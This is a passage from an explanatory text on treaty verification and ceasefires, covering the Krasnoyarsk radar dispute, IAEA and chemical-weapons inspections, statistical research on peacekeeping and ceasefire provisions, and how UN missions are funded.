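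Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told the senators that privacy let the two sides clear up ambiguous evidence before outsiders concluded that the treaty was collapsing. It also let the United States bring up the radar tests without exposing its intelligence sources. But the commission could not repair a badly drafted treaty. SALT I restricted "heavy" missiles without an agreed definition of heavy. When the Soviets deployed a larger "light" missile, the SS-19, the commissioners discussed it and left the question to the SALT II negotiators.

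### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. Such a defence needs large radars that take years to build, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards. In July 1983 American intelligence spotted such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced north-east across thousands of miles of Soviet territory.

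Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, used a leaked secret report to describe the exchange in the commission. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, said that the radar violated the treaty and asked the Soviets to stop work until the two sides resolved the matter. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused, calling the charge "groundless" and saying that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Ellis answered that the radar was in the wrong place to follow Soviet spacecraft during takeoff or landing, and that it filled an obvious gap in the Soviet early-warning network.

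Some Soviet officials knew that Ellis was right. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, conceded in an internal note, since published by George Washington University, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because it faced inwards. Soviet officials later said that a permitted site in the far north-east would have cost much more. If so, the Soviet Union broke the treaty to save money, but American analysts could see only a radar that would be useful in a nationwide defence.

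Moscow tried several times to settle the dispute without admitting fault. In 1987 it let American visitors tour the unfinished site. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, which would have restricted Ronald Reagan's planned missile defences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Moscow also proposed turning the radar into a space centre. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to get an admission that the Soviets were determined not to make.

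The United States insisted that the radar be demolished and refused to give up its own disputed radars in Greenland and England in return. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), issued that August, it said it could not conclude a START agreement while the radar stood. It also threatened to declare a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to suspend or end the ABM Treaty.

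In September 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the American secretary of state that Moscow would dismantle the radar completely. On 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" had "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the truth, although Katayev had written it down almost three years earlier.

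Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Reagan, had dismissed the commission as "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" when "the problem is violations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The Krasnoyarsk case largely supports his view. The commission gave the United States a place to complain, but the Soviets took six years to give way, and by then a new Soviet leadership wanted START. But the delay did little military harm because the radar never went into operation. By Nitze's standard, the treaty's verification had worked, since it revealed the violation years before the Soviets could use it.

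### Who has to make the accusation?

A treaty with many members can give an international body the job of investigating. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states without nuclear weapons are not making them. If its inspectors find a serious discrepancy, they report it to the director general, who takes it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The Board can find a state in non-compliance by majority vote, order it to comply, and report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

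This route can be slow, and it doesn't always lead to action. An Iranian opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. In 2011 the Board reported Syria to the Council over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier. Russia and China voted against the report, and the Council took no action.

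The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has routine inspections too, but it lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or limiting which rooms inspectors enter.

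No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the United States has publicly accused several members of cheating. The host can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site, which may be long enough to clean it up. Suppose an accuser is 70% sure that a site is illegal, and inspectors would find proof at an illegal site half the time. There is then a 65% chance that they find nothing. If that happens, the accuser should still think the site is 54% likely to be illegal, but the accused could tell the world that inspectors had cleared it.

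The IAEA's inspectors don't face this difficulty in the same way, because they raise most questions as part of their normal work, and no government has to risk its reputation on the answer. The agency's special inspections, which go beyond routine visits, are closer to a challenge and have also been rare. North Korea refused one in 1993 and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

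### When the accused is a great power

Critics argue that settlement bodies fail when a great power must give way. In 1986 the ICJ ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Permanent members can also use the veto to protect allies. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of an international investigation that had blamed Syria for a chemical attack.

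The World Trade Organization (WTO) was designed so that a losing country could not veto a ruling. In 2003 the United States lifted tariffs on steel after losing a case and facing European retaliation worth about $2.2 billion. But the WTO's members appoint the judges of its Appellate Body by consensus, so one country can block an appointment. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers and blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear an appeal. A government that loses a case can therefore keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing it. The European Union, China and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

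Settlement between great powers can still be useful. Most questions that arise under a treaty are too small for a government to risk the whole agreement over, and technical bodies have quietly settled many of them. The commission in Geneva dealt with the silos and shelters while each side had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. Its successor under START I handled matters as minor as the decals inspectors used to tell a Minuteman II from a Minuteman III, according to a U.S. Department of Defense document. Left unresolved, small discrepancies like these could have looked like cheating.

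India and Pakistan have had a similar body since 1960, when they signed a treaty to share the rivers of the Indus basin. Each country appoints a commissioner, and questions the commissioners can't resolve may go to a neutral expert or to arbitrators. The commission survived the wars of 1965 and 1971. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan and suspended its participation in the treaty. The commissioners had procedures for disputes about dams and river flows, but none that could keep India participating.

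## Does peacekeeping keep the peace?

A ceasefire often stops a war without settling the dispute behind it. The UN or another outside body may then send peacekeepers to prevent the fighting from resuming. UN observers have watched the ceasefire line in Kashmir since 1949, but India and Pakistan have fought several times since, so it isn't obvious that peacekeepers help.

The smallest missions consist of a few dozen to several hundred unarmed observers, who watch a ceasefire line and investigate complaints. The UN sent its first observers to Palestine in 1948. Other missions put lightly armed soldiers between two armies, as the UN first did in 1956, when Britain, France and Israel were withdrawing from Egypt. These buffer forces have had about 1,200 to 13,000 troops. Both kinds of mission need the consent of the warring sides, and the soldiers may use force only in self-defence.

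Since 1989 most new missions have gone to civil wars, where there may be no clear line between the sides to monitor. Multidimensional missions add civilians and police, who monitor elections, train local police and sometimes govern the country temporarily. Enforcement missions may use force without every side's consent. Many of the largest missions since 1999 have combined the two, supporting a settlement with the government's consent and using force to protect civilians.

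### How a small force can prevent a war

Each side keeps a ceasefire because it expects the other to retaliate if it attacks. In *Interstate Peacekeeping*, Fortna (2004) argues that a ceasefire can still break down if one side decides an attack is worth the retaliation, if it wrongly fears that the other is about to attack, or if a stray shot starts a round of reprisals that neither wanted. Peacekeepers can make each of these less likely.

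Peacekeepers change the incentive to attack only slightly. A few thousand soldiers can't stop an army, but they can get in its way, spot preparations for a surprise attack and report who started the fighting. In 1965 Pakistan sent guerrillas into Indian-controlled Kashmir instead of invading openly, apparently to avoid looking like the aggressor. UN observers reported this to New York, but the secretary-general, U Thant, didn't publish their report because he thought that blaming Pakistan would make it harder to stop the fighting. India was the first to cross the ceasefire line openly, and at first got the blame. Fortna finds little evidence that fear of such publicity deterred governments during the cold war.

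Peacekeepers do more to reduce uncertainty. They act as referees when each side accuses the other of shooting first. A government that agrees to host them also signals that it doesn't plan to attack, as it does when it gives notice of an exercise. In the game of distrust, a general attacks unless the neighbour is at least two-thirds likely to be peaceful. Suppose that of 100 neighbours, 60 are peaceful and 40 plan to attack, and that 54 of the peaceful ones and 16 of the others would accept peacekeepers. A neighbour that accepts is 77% likely to be peaceful, so the general holds back, while one that refuses is only 20% likely to be peaceful.

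Withdrawing consent has the opposite effect. When Egypt expelled the UN buffer force from Sinai in May 1967, Israel took this as a sign that an attack was coming, and attacked first.

Fortna thinks peacekeepers may contribute most by controlling accidents. When shooting breaks out, they can arrange a local truce between commanders who won't talk to each other. A government can also respond to a minor violation by complaining to the peacekeepers, which looks stronger than doing nothing and is safer than shooting back.

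The Organization of American States sent 33 observers to the border between El Salvador and Honduras after their war in 1969. It withdrew nearly all of them within six months, sent them back when clashes resumed, and withdrew them again in 1971, although both governments wanted them to stay. Serious fighting broke out in 1976, and the observers returned. The border was calmer when they were there. This is useful evidence because we can compare the same two countries with and without observers. But the observers came back when fighting was at its worst, and some of the fighting would probably have died down anyway.

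### Why the raw figures mislead

Fortna's article covers 48 ceasefires in wars between states. *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, which Fortna also published in 2004, covers 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars, 55 of them after the cold war.

| | Wars between states, 1946–97 | Civil wars, 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with peacekeepers | 34 | 34 |
| Cases without | 14 | 21 |
| War resumed with peacekeepers | 53% | 32% |
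| War resumed without | 21% | 43% |
| Estimated effect on the risk of war, after allowing for other causes | Down more than 85% | Down almost 70% |

War between states was more than twice as likely to resume where peacekeepers were present. But peacekeepers, like mediators, may get the hardest cases. Suppose there are 80 ceasefires, half of them fragile and half stable, and peacekeepers go to 30 of the fragile ones and 10 of the stable ones. They cut the chance of another war from 80% to 60% in the fragile cases and from 20% to 10% in the stable ones. War then resumes in 19 of the 40 cases with peacekeepers and only 14 of the 40 without, even though the peacekeepers helped in both groups. Peacekeeping could also look more effective than it is, if the UN prefers easy cases where it is unlikely to be embarrassed.

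Fortna therefore checked where peacekeepers go, and found that on the whole they got the harder cases. After wars between states, they were much more likely to arrive if the war had ended in a draw, which tends to leave a less stable peace than a victory. After civil wars, they mostly went where no side had won, and missions that needed consent were less likely after a formal peace treaty than after an informal truce.

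The estimates in the table's last row allow for who won, how many people died and several other influences on whether peace lasts. If a ceasefire without peacekeepers has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, an 85% reduction lowers that chance to 1.5%. The chance of collapse within ten years then falls from 65% to 14%.

For wars between states, though, this estimate rests on few independent cases. Fortna's list counts each pair of enemies separately, so the failure of one truce in Palestine in 1948 appears five times. Of the 18 failures with peacekeepers present, 15 were between Israel and Arab states. Elsewhere, war resumed after three of 17 ceasefires with peacekeepers and two of 12 without, almost the same rate. Fortna's statistics adjust for this clustering, but that doesn't increase the number of independent cases.

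There is more evidence on civil wars, and most later research is about them. Fortna estimated that after the cold war, buffer forces and observers each cut the risk of renewed civil war by more than 80%, multidimensional missions by a little over half and enforcement missions by a little under half. Only the estimate for buffer forces was statistically significant on its own. For the whole period since the 1940s, she estimated that peacekeeping cut the risk by about 30%, but this result could have been due to chance. Fortna later put the reduction at about half in a book on civil wars, which she discussed with Legatis in *Warts and All, Peacekeeping Works* (2011).

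Adjusting for known differences between conflicts doesn't remove the differences that researchers can't measure. If diplomats send peacekeepers where they sense that the leaders want peace, researchers will mistake the effect of the leaders' goodwill for an effect of the mission. The political scientists Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti tried to make fairer comparisons by matching each civil war that had a UN mission with similar wars that did not. They found that missions made peace last longer after a war but did not help to end a war still under way.

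Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek found that sending more peacekeepers reduced killings of civilians. They used the rotation of African countries through temporary seats on the Security Council, which affects where peacekeepers go because a country with a seat can steer them towards the wars it cares about. This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison, provided that a seat doesn't change those wars in some other way.

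*The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2020) reviews the research and concludes that scholars should move from asking whether peacekeeping works to asking how, when and why it does. The review includes Fortna's own work, but researchers using quite different methods have reached similar results.

### Which peacekeepers, and how many?

The International Peace Institute's *Being Present Where It Counts* (2025) cites a study of African missions from 2000 to 2011, which found that peacekeepers protected civilians from rebels in the places where they were stationed, but struggled to protect them from government forces. A mission usually needs the government's permission to stay, so it has to be careful about confronting the army.

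Police may do more than soldiers to reduce violence after a civil war. Research by the political scientist Corinne Bara, reported by The World (2020), found that sending 400 UN police predicted a 50% drop in violence over the next five years, while the number of soldiers made no difference. Much of the violence after a war comes from local gangs and feuds, which UN police can work with local police to address.

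Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019), in *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, built a statistical model of how missions affect the start, escalation, continuation and return of civil conflict, then used it to simulate the years 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. In their summary, *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective* (2018), they count six major conflicts in the world in 2013. They estimate there would have been nine or ten if the UN had stopped all peacekeeping in 2001, and two or three if it had sent large missions with strong mandates to most conflicts.

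The ambitious policy would have cost $200 billion over 13 years and saved about 150,000 lives compared with no peacekeeping. That is about $1.3 million per death avoided, without counting deaths from hunger and disease.

These figures are probably too optimistic. The six conflicts in 2013 were in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iraq, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria. Congo already had one of the UN's largest missions. Fortna found that peacekeepers rarely go to countries with large armies, so past missions are weak evidence of what one could do in Pakistan, and Russia would have vetoed a strong mission in Syria. The study also attributes most of the effect to more ambitious missions, whereas Fortna found the largest effects for observers and buffer forces. This may be because Fortna studied only whether peace lasted after fighting stopped, while the study's simulation includes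 ongoing wars, where a few unarmed observers can do very little.

### What happens when peacekeepers leave?

If a peacekeeping mission can never leave, it hasn't produced a peace that lasts without it. Runge (2026) notes in *Leaving on a High Note?* that research on the effects of withdrawal is at an early stage and its results so far are mixed.

*In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng, 2025) divided Africa into squares about 55 km across and traced violence in them from 1994 to 2020. After UN peacekeepers arrived in a square, deadly violence became and stayed less likely there than in other squares in the same country and year. But deaths rose in the long run as peacekeepers withdrew, which suggests that violence became rarer but deadlier when it occurred.

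But missions don't leave at random. They may go because they have succeeded, because the money has run out or because the government wants them out, as Mali's military rulers did in 2023. A government about to launch an offensive may expel the peacekeepers first, and the offensive would then explain both the withdrawal and the deaths that follow. Kissling and Smidt (2023), however, argue that troop cuts themselves lead to a rise in violence around elections soon afterwards, because violence is easier to organise when fewer outsiders are watching.

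Researchers also disagree about whether peacekeeping helps the economy. Zeng measured economic activity by the brightness of night lights in satellite images and found little sign that peacekeepers improved it. *Do the Lights Stay On?* (Cil, Fjelde and colleagues, 2025) found local economic gains that continued, slowly, after missions left. Improvements in government seem less durable. According to the Challenges Forum's *What is the State of the State when UN Peacekeeping Operations Leave?*, many of them disappear after a mission closes, and democracy and the rule of law may decline.

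Darfur, in western Sudan, is one of the worst cases of what can happen after peacekeepers leave. Between 2019 and 2021 they handed over most of their camps to local authorities and partners, and looters stripped most of the camps within days, according to Peace News' *Why Is It So Hard for Peace Operations to Exit Well?*. Civil war broke out in Sudan in April 2023, and militias killed thousands of people in Darfur that year. Liberia and Sierra Leone, by contrast, have stayed at peace since their missions left. What happens after missions leave has become a more urgent question because the Security Council has stopped replacing the ones it closes. By June 2025 it had not authorised a new mission for more than a decade, according to NRC's *Protection after UN peacekeeping mission departures*.

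### Abuse, cholera and failed missions

Some peacekeepers have harmed the people they were sent to protect. In Haiti, UN investigators found that more than 100 Sri Lankan soldiers had sexually exploited children between 2004 and 2007. Sri Lanka brought 114 of them home, but none went to prison. The UN can send soldiers home, but only their own country can prosecute them, and it may prefer to avoid the publicity.

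Exploitation can also be widespread. A survey led by the political scientist Bernd Beber estimated that more than half of women aged 18 to 30 in Monrovia, Liberia's capital, had exchanged sex for money or goods, and that over three-quarters of those women had done so with UN personnel, which UN rules forbid. The German foundation FES has published a warning that abuse also undermines the legitimacy a mission needs to gain local people's cooperation.

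In October 2010 sewage from a base housing Nepalese peacekeepers leaked into a tributary of Haiti's main river. The cholera epidemic that followed made about 800,000 people ill and killed about 10,000, in a country with no recorded outbreak for at least a century. The UN used its legal immunity to block claims for compensation and did not apologise until December 2016. The death toll is about a fifteenth of the number of lives that Hegre and colleagues estimate an ambitious worldwide peacekeeping programme would have saved.

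Studies that measure only whether war resumes, or how many people die in fighting, leave out these harms, so their estimates overstate the good that missions do. Still, the harms are better reasons to prosecute abusers and treat sewage than to leave ceasefires unmonitored.

Other missions failed at their main task. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, the Security Council voted to cut its force there from about 2,500 to 270. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys from Srebrenica, a UN "safe area" that Dutch peacekeepers were supposed to protect. ADF's *U.N. Peacekeeping Missions Face New Tests* (2024) quotes the researcher Cedric de Coning, who found that missions in Mali, Congo and the Central African Republic could not protect civilians "at a scale matching the expectations raised by their mandates".

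Supporters of peacekeeping reply that failures get more news coverage than ceasefires that hold. Fortna's data include Rwanda as a failure and still show a benefit on average. But they don't include Srebrenica, because it fell while the war was still going on. So the average effect of missions after a ceasefire is no reason to expect a small force to protect people in the middle of a war.

### Does a quiet ceasefire remove the pressure to settle?

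The UN sent peacekeepers to Cyprus in 1964. They are still there, and the island is still divided. Greig and Diehl, in *Peacekeeping*, argue that successful missions can prevent peace settlements. Fighting shows each side how strong the other is, and a painful stalemate gives both a reason to compromise. Peacekeepers interrupt the fighting before either happens, so leaders can put off concessions and hope for better terms.

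Greig and Diehl studied wars since 1945 and found that talks and mediation were much less likely when peacekeepers were present, both in civil wars and in wars between states. When talks did happen, a settlement was less likely with peacekeepers present in wars between states, and no more likely in civil wars. The selection problem may again explain part of this, since peacekeepers tend to go where nobody has won, and some of those disputes would have been hard to settle anyway.

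They also wrongly cite the Camp David accords of 1978 as an agreement reached without peacekeepers. A UN buffer force stood between the Egyptian and Israeli armies in the Sinai from 1973 to 1979. Fortna uses the same case to argue the opposite, saying it is hard to imagine Egypt's president visiting Jerusalem while the two armies were still clashing.

Even if peacekeepers delay settlements, withholding them until a stalemate may be worse. Greig and Diehl accept that people will die during the wait, that the war may spread to neighbouring countries, and that a settlement may never come. They suggest that promising peacekeepers may help more than having them present during talks, since enemies may be more willing to sign if they know a force will arrive afterwards to guard the agreement.

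## Which provisions of a ceasefire make peace last?

Besides inviting peacekeepers, enemies who stop fighting can separate their troops, limit their weapons, open a hotline, set up a joint commission or find an outside power to guarantee the truce. Fortna compared these provisions in an article, *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), and a book, *Peace Time* (2004). Simmons and Steinberg (2007) reprinted a shortened version of the article in *International Law and International Relations*. Her work is unusual in applying the same test to arms limits, confidence-building, dispute resolution and peacekeeping.

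### How the comparison works

The article uses the same 48 ceasefires between states as Fortna's research on peacekeeping. It counts any break in the fighting as a ceasefire, even if the war soon resumed. Historians tend to forget truces that failed, and leaving them out would have made the provisions look more effective than they were. The shortest truce, in Cyprus in 1974, lasted two weeks, while the one in Korea was still holding when the data ended in 1997. By then, 21 of the 48 had ended in another war. Smaller clashes did not count as failures.

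Fortna coded the provisions from the texts of agreements and from histories of each conflict. A "full" demilitarised zone, for example, had to be at least 2 km wide and run the whole length of the ceasefire line. She also scored each agreement's overall strength from 0 to 10, with one point for a demilitarised zone, another for arms limits, half a point for unarmed monitors and so on. As a check, she ranked the agreements by her own judgement, and the ranking largely matched the scores.

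To compare how long peace lasted, she used hazard analysis, also called survival analysis. Medical researchers commonly use it to study how a treatment affects patients' survival (Caplan 2017, *Why Peace endures*). The hazard is the risk that a peace which has held so far will break down in the next short period. A hazard ratio of 0.5 means that a provision is associated with half the usual risk, and a ratio of 2 means double. The method can also use truces that haven't failed yet. In 1997, for example, nobody knew how long peace in Korea would last, but the calculation could include the fact that it had lasted at least 44 years.

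Some ceasefires are harder to keep than others, regardless of their terms. Fortna estimated that a war was over 30 times as likely to resume if it had ended in a draw instead of a clear victory, and eight to ten times as likely if it had threatened one side's existence. The risk was also higher for enemies with a long record of disputes, and lower after wars that killed more people. On these factors alone, the Falklands ceasefire of 1982 had much better prospects than the 1948 truce in Palestine. Fortna controlled for these factors, along with shared borders and shifts in military strength, to test whether the provisions still made a difference.

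### What she found

Overall, peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. Each extra point on the strength index went with a 22% lower risk of war, with a plausible range of 12% to 31%. At that rate, five extra points would cut the risk by about 71%. Very weak agreements did no better than no agreement.

Fortna also tested the provisions one at a time. The ranges below, calculated from her standard errors, show where the true ratio plausibly lies.

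| Provision | Hazard ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Full demilitarised zone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.70 |
| Partial demilitarised zone | 0.43 | 0.17 to 1.1 |
| Explicit guarantee by an outside power | 0 | No failures to measure |
| Joint commission of the two sides | 0 | No failures to measure |
| Unarmed monitors | 0.33 | 0.10 to 1.1 |
| Armed peacekeepers | 0.81 | 0.17 to 3.9 |
| Formal agreement | 0.50 | 0.16 to 1.5 |
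| Withdrawal of forces | 0.72 | 0.17 to 3.1 |
| Confidence-building measures | 0.83 | 0.01 to 52 |
| Arms limits | 1.57 | 0.61 to 4.0 |
| Mediation to reach the ceasefire | 3.79 | 0.51 to 28 |
| Continuing mediation afterwards | 6.27 | 2.4 to 16 |

A full demilitarised zone cut the risk of renewed war by about 90%. Soldiers who can't see each other are less likely to start shooting by accident, and an army that has to cross an empty strip before attacking loses some of the advantage of surprise. Incidents in Kashmir dropped markedly after demilitarised zones were set up there, even though the zones were narrow.

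Detailed agreements also lasted longer, even after Fortna accounted for the other provisions that tend to come with them. Once India and Pakistan had marked their ceasefire line exactly, they stopped edging forward to improve their positions. But they left the line unmarked on the Siachen Glacier, where they fought in the early 1980s.

The two zeros in the table should be interpreted with caution. No ceasefire in the data failed while an outside power explicitly guaranteed it, but such guarantees were uncommon. If only three ceasefires had been guaranteed, and each had the average 21 in 48 chance of failing, all three would have survived by luck 18% of the time. With six ceasefires, the probability is 3%.

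The perfect record of political settlements can be misleading. In nine of the 48 cases, the winner had settled the underlying dispute by force, and none of these ceasefires had failed by 1997. India and Pakistan then went to war again in 1999, and Armenia and Azerbaijan did in 2020. Settlements that both sides agreed to also have a perfect record, but only three wars ended with one.

Joint commissions are the ceasefire equivalent of the consultative commissions in arms control. The two Koreas had one, as did El Salvador and Honduras from 1980. The commissions between Israel and its neighbours settled disputes over fishing and farming rights early on, then broke down as relations worsened. A commission that still meets may therefore be partly a sign that relations between the two governments are tolerable.

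The result for peacekeepers depends on when they arrived. In more than half of the cases where war resumed despite peacekeepers, the mission was left over from before the previous war. When Fortna excluded ceasefires that had only an old mission, leaving 37 ceasefires, new missions appeared to cut the risk of another war by 99.9%. That estimate is implausibly large. The same calculation makes a drawn war about 70,000 times as likely to resume as one with a clear winner, a figure Fortna calls highly exaggerated. Excluding old missions also makes new ones look more effective than they are, because many old missions were once new and failed to prevent a war.

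Fortna found no benefit from arms limits. Her estimate is a 57% increase in risk, but it isn't statistically significant, and it changed sign when she changed the other variables in the model. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 39% cut to a fourfold increase. Demilitarised zones are also arms limits, since they restrict where weapons may go, and they have some of the best evidence of any provision in the table, so the finding can't be generalised to all arms control.

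The evidence on confidence-building measures is weaker still. Fortna estimates that they cut the risk of renewed war by 17%, but the range runs from a 99% cut to a fiftyfold increase. Very few ceasefires included measures such as hotlines between commanders or notice of troop rotations, and she concluded that it was still unclear whether these measures work.

Continuing mediation was associated with a sixfold higher risk of war resuming, probably in part because mediators stay in the worst disputes. Promises to control irregular fighters didn't help. In Kashmir and the Middle East, governments were often using those fighters on purpose.

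Ceasefires combine several provisions, and Fortna had too few cases to test them all at once, so each estimate may include the effects of other provisions. The figure for demilitarised zones, for example, may partly reflect the monitors who patrol them. Testing a dozen provisions separately also creates a 46% chance that at least one would look significant by luck, if the tests were independent.

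### Do agreements only reflect the chances of peace?

Realist scholars, who think power and interest drive what states do, would call these agreements scraps of paper. Like the sceptics about arms treaties, they think enemies who sign a strong agreement would have stayed at peace without one.

In *Peace Time*, Fortna found that states usually put more into an agreement when peace is harder to keep, and she found the same pattern in where peacekeepers are sent. This suggests that a strong agreement is not just a sign that peace was already easy to keep.

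Intentions are a bigger problem because no one can measure them. Imagine 100 pairs of recent enemies. Fifty want peace and accept a demilitarised zone, and fifty are planning another war and refuse one. War resumes between five pairs in the first group and 30 in the second. The zone seems to cut the risk from 60% to 10%, even if it has no effect.

Fortna replies that this objection can't be tested, and that an agreement works partly by revealing intentions, as when a government agrees to host peacekeepers. This is a good answer when two states decide freely, but it is less helpful to a mediator who wants to press a zone on reluctant enemies, because accepting it under pressure reveals little about their intentions.

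### The challengers

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, found that ceasefires made under third-party pressure, which they call "unnatural", were significantly more likely to fail. They also found that ceasefires lasted longer after wars in which the battles had consistently gone the same way.

Werner and Yuen argue that if outsiders stop the fighting early, one side may still expect better terms from another war, an explanation that resembles Greig and Diehl's argument about peacekeepers. Monitors and buffer zones can't do much about that expectation. Werner and Yuen accept that such provisions help, but think getting the terms right may matter more. Fortna's theory is mainly about enemies who would both be better off with peace but can't trust each other, while Werner and Yuen's is about enemies who no longer accept the deal. Some truces surely fail for each reason, so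 the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

The kind of pressure also matters. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, matched ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 that involved outside pressure with similar ones that did not. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, economic pressure made no difference in the long run, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Perhaps belligerents expect a country that has applied only diplomatic pressure to lose interest.

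*Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter 2008) contradicts Fortna. It extended her data to cover 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of an agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. Peace lasted longer when the winner had replaced the loser's government. This effect faded with time if the winner installed a puppet, but not if it installed a democracy.

The longer period may explain much of the disagreement. Fortna's data contain only a few changes of government imposed by the winner, and removing them made no difference to her results. The years Lo and colleagues added include both world wars, and in data this small, a handful of such cases can change the result. After the first, the Treaty of Versailles demilitarised the Rhineland, limited Germany's forces and provided for inspectors, but Germany was fighting Britain and France again 20 years later. After the second,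 the victors oversaw new governments in West Germany and Japan, and neither country has fought them since.

E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* interprets the finding to mean that replacing a government keeps the peace more reliably than sending peacekeepers. But the research measures only renewed war between the same states, so it doesn't count the civil war that followed the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. A government with nuclear weapons is also unlikely to let another state replace it.

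Later statistical work on the same years, 1914 to 2001, estimated how strong an agreement two enemies would sign and how long their peace would last together, rather than separately, and found that strong agreements did help. They made little difference just after a war, when both sides had a similar idea of who would win the next one, but mattered more as time passed and that shared view broke down. Researchers can therefore get opposite answers from roughly the same wars, depending on how they model them. Strong agreements seem more likely than not to help, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

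### Civil wars and Gaza

Research on civil wars is just as unsettled. Ramzi Badran studied conflicts within states from 1946 to 2010 and found that well-designed peace agreements made peace last longer. But Caplan reports that scholars do not agree on what makes peace last.

*Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war ceasefire agreements* found more violations where a ceasefire had more provisions for flexibility. Outside enforcement seemed to reduce violations, but that effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for flexibility. The link between flexibility and violations is some evidence against the argument that exit clauses make arms treaties safer to sign. However, that argument depends on two governments expecting to deal with each other for years, and an armed group fighting for survival may not look so far ahead.

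In January 2025 Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire in phases. Fortna, writing for Good Authority, pointed out that Israeli troops would occupy the agreement's "buffer zones", so the zones would not separate the two sides. There were no plans yet for peacekeepers. She expected the greatest danger at the start and again when the six-week first phase ended. That phase ran out on 1 March with no agreement on the next, and Israel resumed heavy air strikes on 18 March. The collapse fits Fortna's theory, because the agreement lacked several of the provisions she recommends, but it fits Werner and Yuen's equally well, since the two sides had signed under intense international pressure.

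Fortna also wrote that ceasefires generally get sturdier over time, but her estimates support this only weakly. In some versions of her model, the risk of war after ten years is about 40% lower than after one year, and in others it doesn't fall.

### Rivals who have never fought

Fortna suggests that the same provisions should, in theory, also prevent a first war. She can't test this with her data, because every pair of states in it had already fought.

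A recent war changes what the two sides know and want. Each has seen how well the other fights and how destructive another war could be, which may be why more destructive wars led to longer peace. Rivals who have never fought have to guess at both, and they may have no front line to demilitarise. Fortna expects the hardest part would be persuading them to act at all, since giving up territory or admitting foreign troops is easier to justify at home after a war than before one.

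Better data on such rivals would be hard to collect. Suppose each pair has a 1% chance of war a year and a joint commission would halve it. A researcher who followed 20 pairs with a commission and 20 without for ten years could expect one war in the first group and two in the second. A gap that small would often arise by chance, so the study would probably fail to show that commissions help, even if they prevented half of all wars.

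The evidence from ceasefires counts against the strong realist claim that agreements between enemies never matter, though less firmly since Lo and colleagues' reanalysis. It also gives some reason to prefer exact terms to vague ones, and a joint body that meets regularly to an outside mediator who stays indefinitely. But we can't assume the effects would be the same size for two nuclear powers that have never fought each other. For example, we can't use a 90% reduction from a demilitarized zone in Korea or the Golan Heights to estimate what a hotline or a limit on missiles would do for them.

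## Who pays for keeping the peace, and who free-rides?

Someone has to pay the peacekeepers who watch a ceasefire line, and every country that gains from the peace would prefer that others pay. Suppose a mission costs 1,000 and yields benefits of 2,000, of which the largest state receives 400.

| What happens | Largest state's net gain | Everyone else's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for the whole mission | −600 | 1,600 |
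| It pays a 25% share and the others pay theirs | 150 | 850 |
| It pays nothing and the others cover its share | 400 | 600 |
| It pays nothing and nobody covers its share | 300 | 450 |

The last row shows the result if a mission with three-quarters of the money produces three-quarters of the benefits. The largest state still ends up 150 better off by withholding its payment than by paying, while the others lose 400.

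The largest state would pay if the mission would fail without the missing quarter of its funding, because the state would then get nothing from it. So when the UN stretches its cash to keep an underfunded mission going, it protects people on the ground but also weakens the largest payer's reason to pay.

### How the UN sets the bills

The UN addresses free-riding through assessed contributions, which are shares of a common budget that member states are legally bound to pay. In the example, a binding 25% share would stop the largest state from withholding its contribution, and every state would still be better off.

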